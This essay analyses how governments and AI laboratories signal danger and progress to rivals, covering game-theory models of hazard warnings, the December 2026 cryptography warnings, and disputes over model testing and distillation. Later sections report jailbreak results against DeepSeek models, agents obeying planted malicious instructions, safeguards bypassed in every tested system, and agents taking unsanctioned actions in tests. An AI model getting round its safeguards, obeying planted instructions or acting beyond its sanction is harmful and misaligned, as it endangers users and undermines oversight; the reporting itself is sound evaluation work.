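Speeding up costs B 3 units, plus another 3 if the hazard is real, because rushing is then riskier. It brings B 10 units if A is advanced and nothing if A is not. "Advanced" means ahead but still within reach. Without any news, B thinks there is a 22% chance that A is advanced, so speeding up would bring an average of 2.2 and cost an average of 3.6. B waits. Once a warning confirms the hazard, the cost is 6 for certain, and speeding up pays only if B's belief that A is advanced is at least

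$$u = \frac{\text{cost of speeding up once the hazard is confirmed}}{\text{gain if A is advanced}} = \frac{3+3}{10} = 0.6$$

If B learned of the hazard from a random inspection, it would put the chance that A is advanced at 70% and speed up. If the hazard were more serious, adding 5 instead of 3 to the harm from rushing, the threshold for speeding up would be 80%, and no warning would make B speed up.

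But A decides whether to warn, and this changes what B can infer. Suppose A gains 4 from reporting, counting both the lower accident risk and any outside reward. Its reporting burden is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If B speeds up, A loses 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it is not, because an advanced laboratory's lead is more valuable. Advanced laboratories therefore stay silent more often.

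If B never sped up after a warning, every laboratory with evidence and a reporting cost below 4 would report. Of these, 70% would be advanced, so B would want to speed up. If B always sped up, advanced laboratories would report only when their cost was below 1, and the others when it was below 3. Only about 44% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, and B would prefer to wait. In the only stable outcome, B speeds up after 60.61% of warnings. Among laboratories that have found a hazard, 18.18% of the advanced ones and 28.28% of the others report it. B therefore believes that a warning has exactly a 60% chance of coming from an advanced laboratory, which makes it indifferent between speeding up and waiting. If two laboratories had identical evidence and a reporting cost of 3, the advanced one would stay silent and the other would report.

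In the example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders act on it, but B speeding up raises it by 4. When the return to reporting is 4, B speeds up after 60.61% of warnings, so the average warning lowers the risk by about 0.58 points (3 − 0.6061 × 4). Only 4.24% of evaluations lead to a warning, so the risk falls by 0.0244 points averaged over all evaluations. When the return is 7, B speeds up after every warning, and each warning raises the risk by 1 point. Since 7.67% of evaluations then lead to a warning, the risk rises by 0.0767 points on average.

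| A's return to reporting | Chance of pursuit after a public warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 11.4% | −0.0202 |
| 2.475 (the safest level) | 37.5% | −0.0394 |
| 4 | 60.61% | −0.0244 |
| 7 | 100% | +0.0767 |
| 4, with a confidential channel | 8.33% | −0.1593 |

These changes are small beside the example's starting risk of 3.6%, and Ding chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, not to estimate anything, so the pattern is more informative than the sizes. In the example, a modest reward for reporting makes everyone safer, because laboratories ignore the harm an accident would do to others and so warn too rarely. Once the return passes 4.95, warnings do more harm than good.

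In the model, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk when laboratories get no outside reward for giving them. A laboratory that would be harmed by an accident would not warn if it expected rivals to speed up in response and make an accident more likely. Warnings are no longer guaranteed to reduce risk if the laboratory gains publicity or a subsidy by giving them. The guarantee can also fail if a warning protects the laboratory's own users while the rivals' faster work endangers other people.

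### Telling defenders without telling the rival

The last row of the table adds a private route, which lets A report to defenders without B finding out. In the example it reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers the accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, and A's return from using it is 3.75 instead of 4.

An advanced laboratory that reports privately gives up 0.25 to avoid a possible loss of 3, which is worthwhile if the chance of pursuit is above 0.25/3, or 8.33%. If the chance were higher than that, every advanced laboratory would report privately, only laboratories with no lead would warn publicly, and B would have no reason to pursue them. If it were lower, every advanced laboratory would report publicly and B would pursue. The chance of pursuit therefore settles at 8.33%.

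More laboratories now report, including 31.25% of the advanced ones that have evidence. About two thirds of this 31.25% still report publicly. Private reports account for less than a fifth of the fall in accident risk. Most of the fall comes from public warnings, which have become more common and much less likely to provoke a rival.

All this depends on the private channel staying private. A laboratory that expected leaks would again have to choose between staying silent and risking pursuit by its rivals, so how well the recipient protects the reports matters as much as the reward for making them.

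### From laboratories to governments

The model is about laboratories, and applying it to governments is an inference that Ding does not make. Some of its assumptions carry over well. Losing control of an AI system could harm both the state that gave the warning and its rival. Governments can also reach defenders, often more of them than a company can. A dangerous finding still suggests progress somewhere, though the link is weaker for a government because its testers may examine models from several companies, some of them foreign.

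Britain's AI Security Institute tests models built by American companies, so Beijing can learn about American progress from a British warning. Because Britain has little lead to protect, it has less reason to stay silent when the tested company is far ahead. In Ding's terms, a rival's pursuit would harm the sender equally whether or not the laboratory was advanced. Warnings would then be as revealing as random inspections, and the rival in the example would speed up after every one. A government with little lead to protect may be easier to believe about the danger and, for the same reason, more likely to prompt rivals to speed up.

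Rivals can also learn about a laboratory's progress from compulsory reporting. Ding points out that they learn more from a finding the laboratory had to publish than from the same finding published by choice. A government that required companies to report hazards could limit what rivals learn by keeping the reports confidential.

Other assumptions fit governments badly. Ding assumes that a warning is proof, whereas a speech such as Burnham's is mostly assertion. A rival might dismiss the danger as politics and still conclude that American companies had built something remarkable. In the example, B's threshold would fall from 60% to 30% if it ignored the hazard completely. Because politicians also gain outside rewards from warning, such as support, attention and budgets, the warnings they choose to give won't necessarily reduce the risk.

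Another difference is that laboratories in the model compete for a market, while states may think their security is at stake. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a 2024 argument by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that governments which take AI's danger seriously will also see that predominance is at stake. If he is right, a more frightening warning makes rushing look more dangerous but also makes catching up look more valuable, so it may not slow a rival at all.

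### When the leader is out of reach

Everything so far assumes that the rival can still catch up. Ding notes that an insurmountable lead would reverse the result. Suppose speeding up were worth 10 to B if A was not advanced, and nothing if A was, because A would win anyway. With the other figures unchanged, B would be hurrying before any warning, since its expected gain of 7.8 would exceed its cost of 3.6. If a random inspection found a hazard, the news would raise B's estimate of the chance that A was advanced from 22% to 70%. The expected gain would fall to 3, the cost would rise to 6, and B would slow down. Both kinds of news would then discourage B from hurrying, and advanced laboratories would have a reason to advertise their progress.

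A start-up may give up when it sees an unbeatable lead, abandoning a product once a larger company has launched a better one. It is riskier to assume that a state will do the same, because states can also use force. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, an exercise in which people play governments and AI companies. Players often split into national blocs, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner deploying its most powerful AI. The evidence is the recollections of three facilitators, and players risk nothing by starting an imaginary war. Still, a government that displays an unbeatable lead to discourage a rival might provoke an attack.

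### Does more information make a race safer?

Competitors learn about each other partly through warnings, and economists disagree about whether such knowledge helps. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can improve their chance of finishing first by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own.

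Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, traced this result to the earlier model's assumption that the team with the best performance always wins, which leaves no role for luck. In their own model, two states with given capabilities each choose a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that their technology works without disaster if they win. Safety reduces performance one for one, and a parameter called decisiveness controls how reliably the better performer wins.

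When the better performer always wins and everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the states, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity measures how much a state loses when its rival wins safely. If enmity is 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.09 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster if it wins. A lead of 0.45 raises the safety level to 0.5, and with a lead of 0.9 the leader takes every precaution. Public information can therefore raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how far apart the states discover they are.

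If luck plays a larger part, a small lead matters less and neither side gains much by cutting corners. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness (how strongly a lead determines who wins) is above about 6, and safer when it is below. At 6, their formula gives a performance lead of 0.1 about a 65% chance of winning, on a scale where capability runs up to 1.44. Risk is often lowest when states know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, but no government can choose that.

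Cases from the Cold War illustrate the argument, though they fit it unevenly. The United States learned from the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 that it was close behind, and it put up its own satellite within four months. Around the same time, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped the Americans would give up, but they could not check the claim and built missiles quickly.

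The missile case supports the model less than it appears to. The United States learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Under the model, knowledge of such a large lead should have slowed the race, yet the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Something besides mistaken beliefs about Soviet progress must have driven the build-up.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give a different reason to prefer openness. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other's progress. A firm that holds back risks its rival secretly pressing ahead. The longer a company hides a new capability, the larger the lead it can build before anyone reacts, and the harder it is to sustain restraint. Ding also cites *The simple game theory of AI race* by Biais, Landier and Vives (2026) among the models in which restraint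 and risk-taking depend on how well rivals can observe each other.

In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu, each side chooses once how much safety to sacrifice, so information only helps it decide whether cutting corners is worthwhile. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish cheating, and information also helps them catch it. For governments, this favours a steady flow of information about what each side is building over an occasional dramatic revelation. Suddenly disclosing that two states are equally advanced could be dangerous if neither can monitor what the other does next.

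### Does danger deter anyone?

Fudenberg and Koh's model also suggests when news of a hazard should slow rivals down. In the model, two firms choose how fast their capabilities advance, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once capabilities are ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Suppose profits would grow by 4% a year if the firms raced and by 2% if they kept capabilities level with safety research. Both firms would do better by holding back together if racing carried a risk of disaster above 2% a year.

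In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which they built for firms, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low. Racing and restraint are both stable when the risk is intermediate, and racing is no longer stable when it is high. A warning that convinced both sides that the risk was high could therefore slow them down without a treaty. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

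Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Suppose deploying a powerful AI first is worth 10, coming second is worth nothing, and deployment by either side gives both an expected loss of 30 from a possible catastrophe. A side that goes first ends up with −20, and one that lets its rival go first ends up with −30. Each side would therefore rather go first than second, though both would be better off if neither deployed. Doubling the expected loss to 60 leaves the advantage of going first at 10, so a more frightening warning does not reduce the incentive to deploy before a rival does.

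The disagreement is about whether restraint by one side lowers the risk. Tan describes a competitor that expects its rival to deploy regardless, so holding back saves nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses keeps the world's most advanced AI at a safer level until its rival catches up. The number of competitors probably matters too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once there are enough firms, they race even though success has negative expected value.

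An experiment offers some support for the pessimists, because its players responded more to their opponent than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were much more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. Increasing the players' own risk reduced unsafe choices on average, but not by enough to rule out chance.

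The companies' own behaviour is mixed evidence. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they had paused development over safety concerns, then resumed once they had new safeguards. News of a hazard can evidently lead a company to pause, at least when it finds the hazard in its own work. It is less clear that a company would pause because a rival or a foreign government warned it.

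### Talking a race into existence

If each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, the language governments use may matter as much as the evidence they release. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race could help to create one. A government whose rival describes AI as a contest it must win has reason to expect that rival to cut corners on safety, and so to think its own caution would be wasted. Vladimir Putin had already used such language in 2017, when he said that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

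Later writers have challenged the idea of a race itself. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly a good idea even for a purely selfish competitor. The reason, according to an essay in TIME, is that one side can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of an AI race might be the AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

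The usual reply is that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, which argues that states might want a pause for their own sake, quotes the American Enterprise Institute's claim that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Bauschard (2026), a critic of the race narrative, agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he doubts that a lead in AI models would turn into military domination, and asks how China would react if the United States did gain an overwhelming advantage.

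Fudenberg and Koh's three levels of risk suggest that either side of this argument could be right, depending on how great the danger is. If the danger is low, competitors race whatever their leaders say. In the middle range, where racing and restraint are both stable, the outcome depends on what competitors expect of each other, so careless talk could set off a race. Speeches cannot show which case applies, because governments that already fear a rival are also the most likely to talk about a race.

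Talk of restraint has the same limitation. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* traces the change to a series of incidents and warnings from researchers, but says the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. The statements might help if they changed what each company expected of the others, but until someone slows down, they are weak evidence that anyone will.

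### What the Mythos announcement can prove

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 looks like an ideal test of how rivals respond. It contained a serious warning about software vulnerabilities, and a week later OpenAI expanded its trusted-access programme for cyber security. Later that month Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing".

A week is little time to plan and launch an expansion, so OpenAI may well have been preparing it already. If OpenAI would have expanded the programme in April anyway, the timing is not evidence that the warning had any effect. Anthropic's published test results also complicate the comparison, because Ding's laboratory B has to infer progress from the warning alone.

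It is also unclear whether the expansion was an attempt to match Anthropic. Giving more defenders access to AI tools could reduce the danger Anthropic had described, which would make it the protective response that warnings are meant to produce. Ding cautions against counting such steps as acceleration. Altman's remark does not settle the question. It suggests that he saw the warning partly as an advertisement for Anthropic's model, but a competitor who scorns an advertisement may still hurry to match the product, or may do nothing.

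Chinese reactions to Mythos raise the same problem, and outsiders know less about Chinese companies' plans. To show that the warning sped up a competitor, an investigator would need the competitor's schedules for computing power, training and release from before the announcement, and evidence that the competitor then brought forward work on new capabilities. Companies rarely publish such schedules.

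## What happens when a government releases or withholds technical evidence?

A company's internal schedules could persuade people who would never take its word. Governments can also offer evidence about AI instead of assertions, by releasing test results, data or a repeatable demonstration that receivers can check for themselves. This is called verifiable disclosure.

Suppose the rival that gives a 30% probability to the claim that a dangerous capability is near receives a test from the sender, runs it on its own computers, and sees it succeed. The rival thinks the sender could produce a successful test with probability 0.8 if the claim were true, but only 0.01 if it were false. Its belief in the claim therefore rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.007), or about 97%. The rival can reach that figure even if it thinks the sender lies habitually, because the sender could rarely produce a successful test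 for a false claim.

### When silence counts as bad news

When senders can prove good news, receivers have reason to suspect that those who prove nothing have bad news. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out what follows from this in 1981, and their argument is now called unravelling.

Suppose a government has tested the safeguards on its country's leading AI model. The score is 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, each equally likely, and the government wants a foreign receiver's estimate of the score to be as high as possible. It can publish the score with proof or withhold it, but it cannot fake a score.

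If governments always kept quiet, the receiver would guess 50, the average score. A government that scored 75 or 100 would therefore publish. Silence would then mean 0, 25 or 50, and the receiver would guess 25, so a government that scored 50 would publish too. Silence would then mean 0 or 25, and the receiver would guess 12.5, so a government that scored 25 would also publish. Only a government that scored 0 would gain nothing by publishing, so the receiver can infer from silence that the score is 0.

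This depends on the receiver knowing that the sender has a result to hide. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in 1985. Suppose half of all governments never ran the test, and their safeguards are about average. A receiver who sees no result now guesses a score of about 39. Governments that scored 0 or 25 therefore stay silent, because the receiver can't tell them apart from governments that never ran the test.

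The harm done by publishing also stops the unravelling, as Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia showed in the early 1980s. Suppose every government has run the test, and publishing the result does harm worth 30 points. Governments with 100 and 75 still publish. A government with 50 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 20, while the receiver would credit it with 25 if it said nothing.

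Real receivers are also less suspicious than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), a laboratory experiment by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, found that senders hid their worst numbers and that receivers overestimated the hidden numbers.

Governments speak to several audiences at once. Proof that a country's AI can find flaws in any computer network might deter an enemy but alarm an ally. An outsider who does not know which audience the government cares about therefore cannot tell which result it would want to hide.

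### Proof that helps the other side

The main risk of disclosing technical evidence about AI is usually to security. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an arms agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but not so much that either side becomes easier to attack. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions, and the states keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the great-power arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. Inspectors thorough enough to rule out hidden Iraqi weapons could also have learned how Saddam Hussein protected himself.

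An AI model can be harder to inspect safely than a missile. An inspector can count missile launchers without learning how to build one, but someone with full access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could copy the model.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI co-hosted, argues that safety research and performance research are separate enough for competitors to share one without the other. Sharing only safety research works well for a method of marking AI-generated images, but less well for dangerous-capability tests, because a high score also reveals progress.

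Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, offer a neater solution because they convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing why. Google researchers used one in March 2026 when they reported that a quantum computer could break a common form of encryption with fewer resources than experts had thought. Others could check the claim without seeing the circuits that would break the encryption. But the technique works only for claims that someone can state mathematically, and no one can yet state "our model is safe" that way.

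### The Smyth Report

The United States faced this trade-off in August 1945. Three days after bombing Nagasaki, it published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an account of the atomic bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted an official text partly to mark the limit of what his scientists could talk about.

His advisers had rules for what the report could include. They would release a fact that mattered to public understanding if, for example, competent scientists could already deduce it, or if a team of about fifteen could discover it in a college laboratory within a year. The report therefore described the physics and the rival methods of making bomb material in some detail. It left out implosion, the technique used in the Nagasaki bomb.

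Soviet officials quickly had the Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of the atomic bomb project, translated into Russian, and they printed about 30,000 copies, according to David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). The first American printing mentioned that an unexpected "poisoning" effect had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford, but the Princeton edition dropped the sentence. Arnold Kramish, who had worked on the American bomb and later studied the Soviet one, pointed out that the Russian translation included it. Someone in Moscow had evidently compared the two editions, and the deletion would have shown them that the sentence mattered.

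It is unclear how much time the Smyth Report saved the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had already given Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union copied that design for its first test in 1949. Holloway thinks espionage saved one or two years. Any engineer could read the published report, whereas only a handful of people were allowed to see the stolen papers. Soviet officials also worried that the stolen material was a trick, and the report gave them an official account to compare it with. Nobody has been able to separate these effects from other influences, and the most useful fact, that a bomb was possible, had been public since Hiroshima.

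### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

In December 2026 the US government tried the opposite approach. It announced a discovery and withheld almost everything about it.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency did so because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. It called these discoveries a "significant threat". The same day the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate ...". Eight technology companies endorsed the guidance that night in *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic,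 2026).

Readers noticed the difference in tone. The Chinese news site ifeng, in *Several AI companies make new cryptography discoveries* (2026), relayed a Reuters report that none of the three agencies had responded to requests for comment. The two statements are compatible, though the agencies did not explain why. Spies already store encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so an attack that is ten years away is an urgent problem for a secret that must last twenty years but a small one for someone paying a bill online.

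That same week, on 30 November, Anthropic had published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards, and many people assumed the NSA was talking about that research. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cleared this up on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new, "valid" and concerned other algorithms, but he would not name them.

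Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the companies in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. They withheld their methods and the exact dates. They also said they would move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

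That last step is the best public evidence that the weaknesses are serious. Replacing a company's encryption in a hurry is expensive and worthwhile mainly if the old encryption is in real danger, which makes it close to a reducible cost in Quek's sense. A Reuters report, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), provides similar evidence. According to its two anonymous sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October. If so, officials were already accepting a delay to American research two months before there was an audience for the signal.

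The rarity of the warning also made it easier to believe. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, a cryptography researcher called such a statement from the NSA "quite rare". However, documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the NSA had planted a weakness in an official standard for generating random numbers, and the standards agency later withdrew the standard. A foreign government that remembers this might wonder why the NSA wants everyone to change their encryption. But the NSA would have had little reason to warn others about the new weaknesses if it meant to exploit them.

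### What the silence gave away

The agencies named no algorithms, so outsiders tried to work out which ones were affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an analysis by Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library. Valsorda looked at which methods the NSA had told operators to remove and which it had tolerated for now. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, and that RSA, an older method, might be safe for a while. He also inferred that the attack would run on ordinary computers, because AI companies had made the discovery and nobody had mentioned progress in quantum computing.

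Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both methods were affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) lists further hints, including one from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had heard from a source that a particular 256-bit curve was "broken". Cryptographers call a curve broken if an attack on it takes less work than expected, even if the attack is still impractical.

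This is a partial unravelling, and not a good outcome for the sender. A capable attacker can follow Valsorda's reasoning as easily as a defender can, and would learn roughly where to search. Ordinary defenders did not know which systems to fix first, and Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade that causes its own failures. If the sender had named the affected algorithms but withheld the method, attackers would have learned little more than they could from Valsorda, and everyone else would have had a list to work from. The case for saying less is stronger if Valsorda's guess is wrong, and only people with access to the classified details know whether it is.

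An attacker would have to rediscover the method itself, and how long that would take depends on how far behind other countries' AI is. One of the Reuters sources cited estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days, and complained that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months of work to the pause. Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". The NSA is also considering security clearances for some researchers and a right to see important findings before anyone else. A rival could take that as a sign that Washington wants to use the next discovery before it warns anybody.

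### How markets and other states reacted

Bitcoin depends on elliptic curves, and traders sold it without waiting for details. It fell 13% on 3 December and touched $50,926, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026), which quotes an analyst who attributed much of the selling to the NSA warning. By 5 December the price was below $41,000, which Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) puts at about half its 4 November level. That comparison overstates the warning's effect, because more than half of the month's loss seems to have come before the 3 December sell-off. Halving implies a price of around $82,000 on 4 November, and a 13% fall to about $51,000 implies around $58,000 just before the sell-off.

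Some bitcoin holders and technology companies took the precautions a warning is supposed to produce. Four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year each moved 50 coins to safer types of address within hours of the warning. Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sped up their switch to stronger encryption.

Chinese media reported the news in two ways, each based on an official US statement. The state news agency Xinhua led with the "major threat" in *US government calls for encryption upgrades to guard against AI code-breaking* (2026). The Shanghai outlet The Paper (2026) reported in its headline that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

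AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes work by researchers in Finland and China, who credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to resist future computers. The researchers reported their findings on 30 November, two days before the American warning, so the work was not a response to the NSA. It is evidence that China already had some of the relevant ability, but it doesn't show that the warning sped anyone up.

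Beijing may have learned more about American progress than about danger from the joint statement. The three agencies opened with American technological leadership, then turned to previously unsolved mathematical problems that American models had solved. Chinese mathematicians can check the published proofs themselves, but they cannot check the weaknesses in encryption, so Beijing had to take the agencies' word about the danger.

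### What an ally's confirmation adds

Britain's confirmation is strong evidence if its experts checked the discovery themselves, but it adds very little if they only repeated what Washington told them. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that the weakness is real, and that an American warning is twice as likely if it is real as if it isn't. The warning raises the outsider's belief to 67%. If British experts then confirm the weakness with a check that is four times as likely to confirm a real weakness as a false one, that belief rises to 89%. If a British official only passes on the American claim, it stays at 67%.

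Whitehouse's account contains a little of both. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and when asked who had made it, he referred the question to the NSA. But he called the discovery "valid", and the NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, whose mathematicians could presumably test an attack once they had seen it. He did not describe any such test. Allies can confirm a mathematical result unusually well because a second team can check the whole argument without trusting the people who wrote it, whereas an ally shown an intelligence report usually has to trust the source.

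Britain's actions were less dramatic. The NCSC kept its deadline for the most important systems at the end of 2030, although Whitehouse stressed that the deadline was not optional. Anthropic and OpenAI were aiming for a date more than three years earlier. Two technology firms may be able to move faster than a country, but an observer who gave more weight to actions than to words would think the companies were more worried than the British government.

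An ally's word also does little to persuade those who distrust the ally. In November the same British agency judged China "highly likely" to make frequent use of AI for hacking by 2028. Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded by accusing Britain of politicising cyber security to hold back Chinese AI. The agency's claim was a forecast that Beijing could not test, so it was easy to reject.

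### Can a rival trust a competitor's test?

The US government has also published tests of Chinese models, and others can at least check these tests. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek models, whose weights are public, and ran them on its own servers.

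The American models did better on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber security, where the best of them solved over 20% more tasks. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. DeepSeek's models also repeated what CAISI considered misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.

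A Chinese reader had reasons to distrust the results before reaching the figures. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented them as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI chose the tests, and some were private, so nobody else could repeat those. The party-narratives test measures something a Chinese regulator would not consider a fault. The comparison may also have been unequal, because companies that run a closed model on their own servers can add filters around it, while a downloaded model comes without them.

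DeepSeek had made that last point itself two weeks earlier, in a paper in *Nature*. It rated its R1 model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of a 2024 OpenAI model, and as much better with DeepSeek's own risk-control system attached. But anyone can download R1 and run it without that system, as criminals presumably would, so the paper doesn't really rebut CAISI.

CAISI's 94% figure deserves more trust than the rhetoric around it. DeepSeek or anyone else could download the weights, apply the same published trick and report a different number, which gives CAISI a reason to be careful. Its claims about private benchmarks deserve less trust, and the claim that American models are safer overall depends on choices about what to measure. A report would be most convincing if its findings embarrassed the tester. For example, hardly anyone in Beijing would question CAISI's methods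 if it announced that a Chinese model had beaten every American one.

### The distillation advisory

Accusations about how a company trained its model are much harder to check. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products.

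Some of the most specific public figures come from Anthropic, one of the alleged victims. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic holds the account records, so outsiders have to trust its method of linking accounts to companies.

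An accused laboratory cannot easily clear itself. It would have to open all its training data to an auditor to prove that it had not used Claude's outputs, which would expose its most valuable secrets. An innocent company would probably refuse, just as a guilty one would, so a refusal is almost no evidence either way. In its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek denied deliberately copying OpenAI's outputs for R1, but acknowledged that its web training data might include text written by other AI models.

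In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique rather than relying on denial, according to Reuters. Reuters also reported that an unnamed American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several. Records of fraudulent accounts could not settle this disagreement, even if everyone accepted them, because they show how much a company took but not how much that helped its models. Any laboratory that had not tried distillation may also have learned from the advisory that Washington thinks it works.

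### Testers with less at stake

Britain's AI Security Institute has less reason than CAISI to favour American companies, since few of the models it tests are British. It has also released Inspect, its evaluation software, so others can run similar tests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute disclosed that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. But it did not name the companies behind most of its results, so readers can see a trend but cannot check a particular score. This is the transparency trade-off again, because the institute sees unreleased models only with companies' permission, and they might withdraw it if the institute embarrassed them.

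Its August 2026 account of ten of its own test runs in which agents took unsanctioned action is more persuasive on this point, because an institute that wanted only to look competent would have had good reason to withhold it.

The *International AI Safety Report* seeks trust through broad international participation. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel. The experts review published research and do no testing of their own, so they cannot confirm a secret such as the cryptographic weaknesses. Some of their evidence may also be out of date by the time they publish, because newer models have been released.

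Having reviewers from different countries is still useful. In 2001 the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed that a decision-maker can learn more by consulting two experts with opposite biases than by consulting either one alone. A sentence that both Chinese and American reviewers will accept is unlikely to be propaganda for either side, though it may be cautious. The United States declined to back the second edition in February 2026, TIME reported. This gave other governments one less reason to think that Washington accepted the evidence, though the evidence itself was unaffected.

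### The testing framework that Washington kept secret

The American government has said even less about its own tests. The Information reported that in early November 2026 the administration was refusing to release information about the framework under which companies give it early access to their most advanced models.

Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies that outsiders will assume the worst, perhaps that the tests are weak or that officials apply them as they please. The government cannot be mistaken for one of Dye's senders with nothing to disclose, because everyone knows that the framework exists. But it does have a good excuse for withholding details, because disclosure could do harm. If it published its test questions, companies could train their models to pass them, and a list of the cyber attacks it worries about would help attackers.

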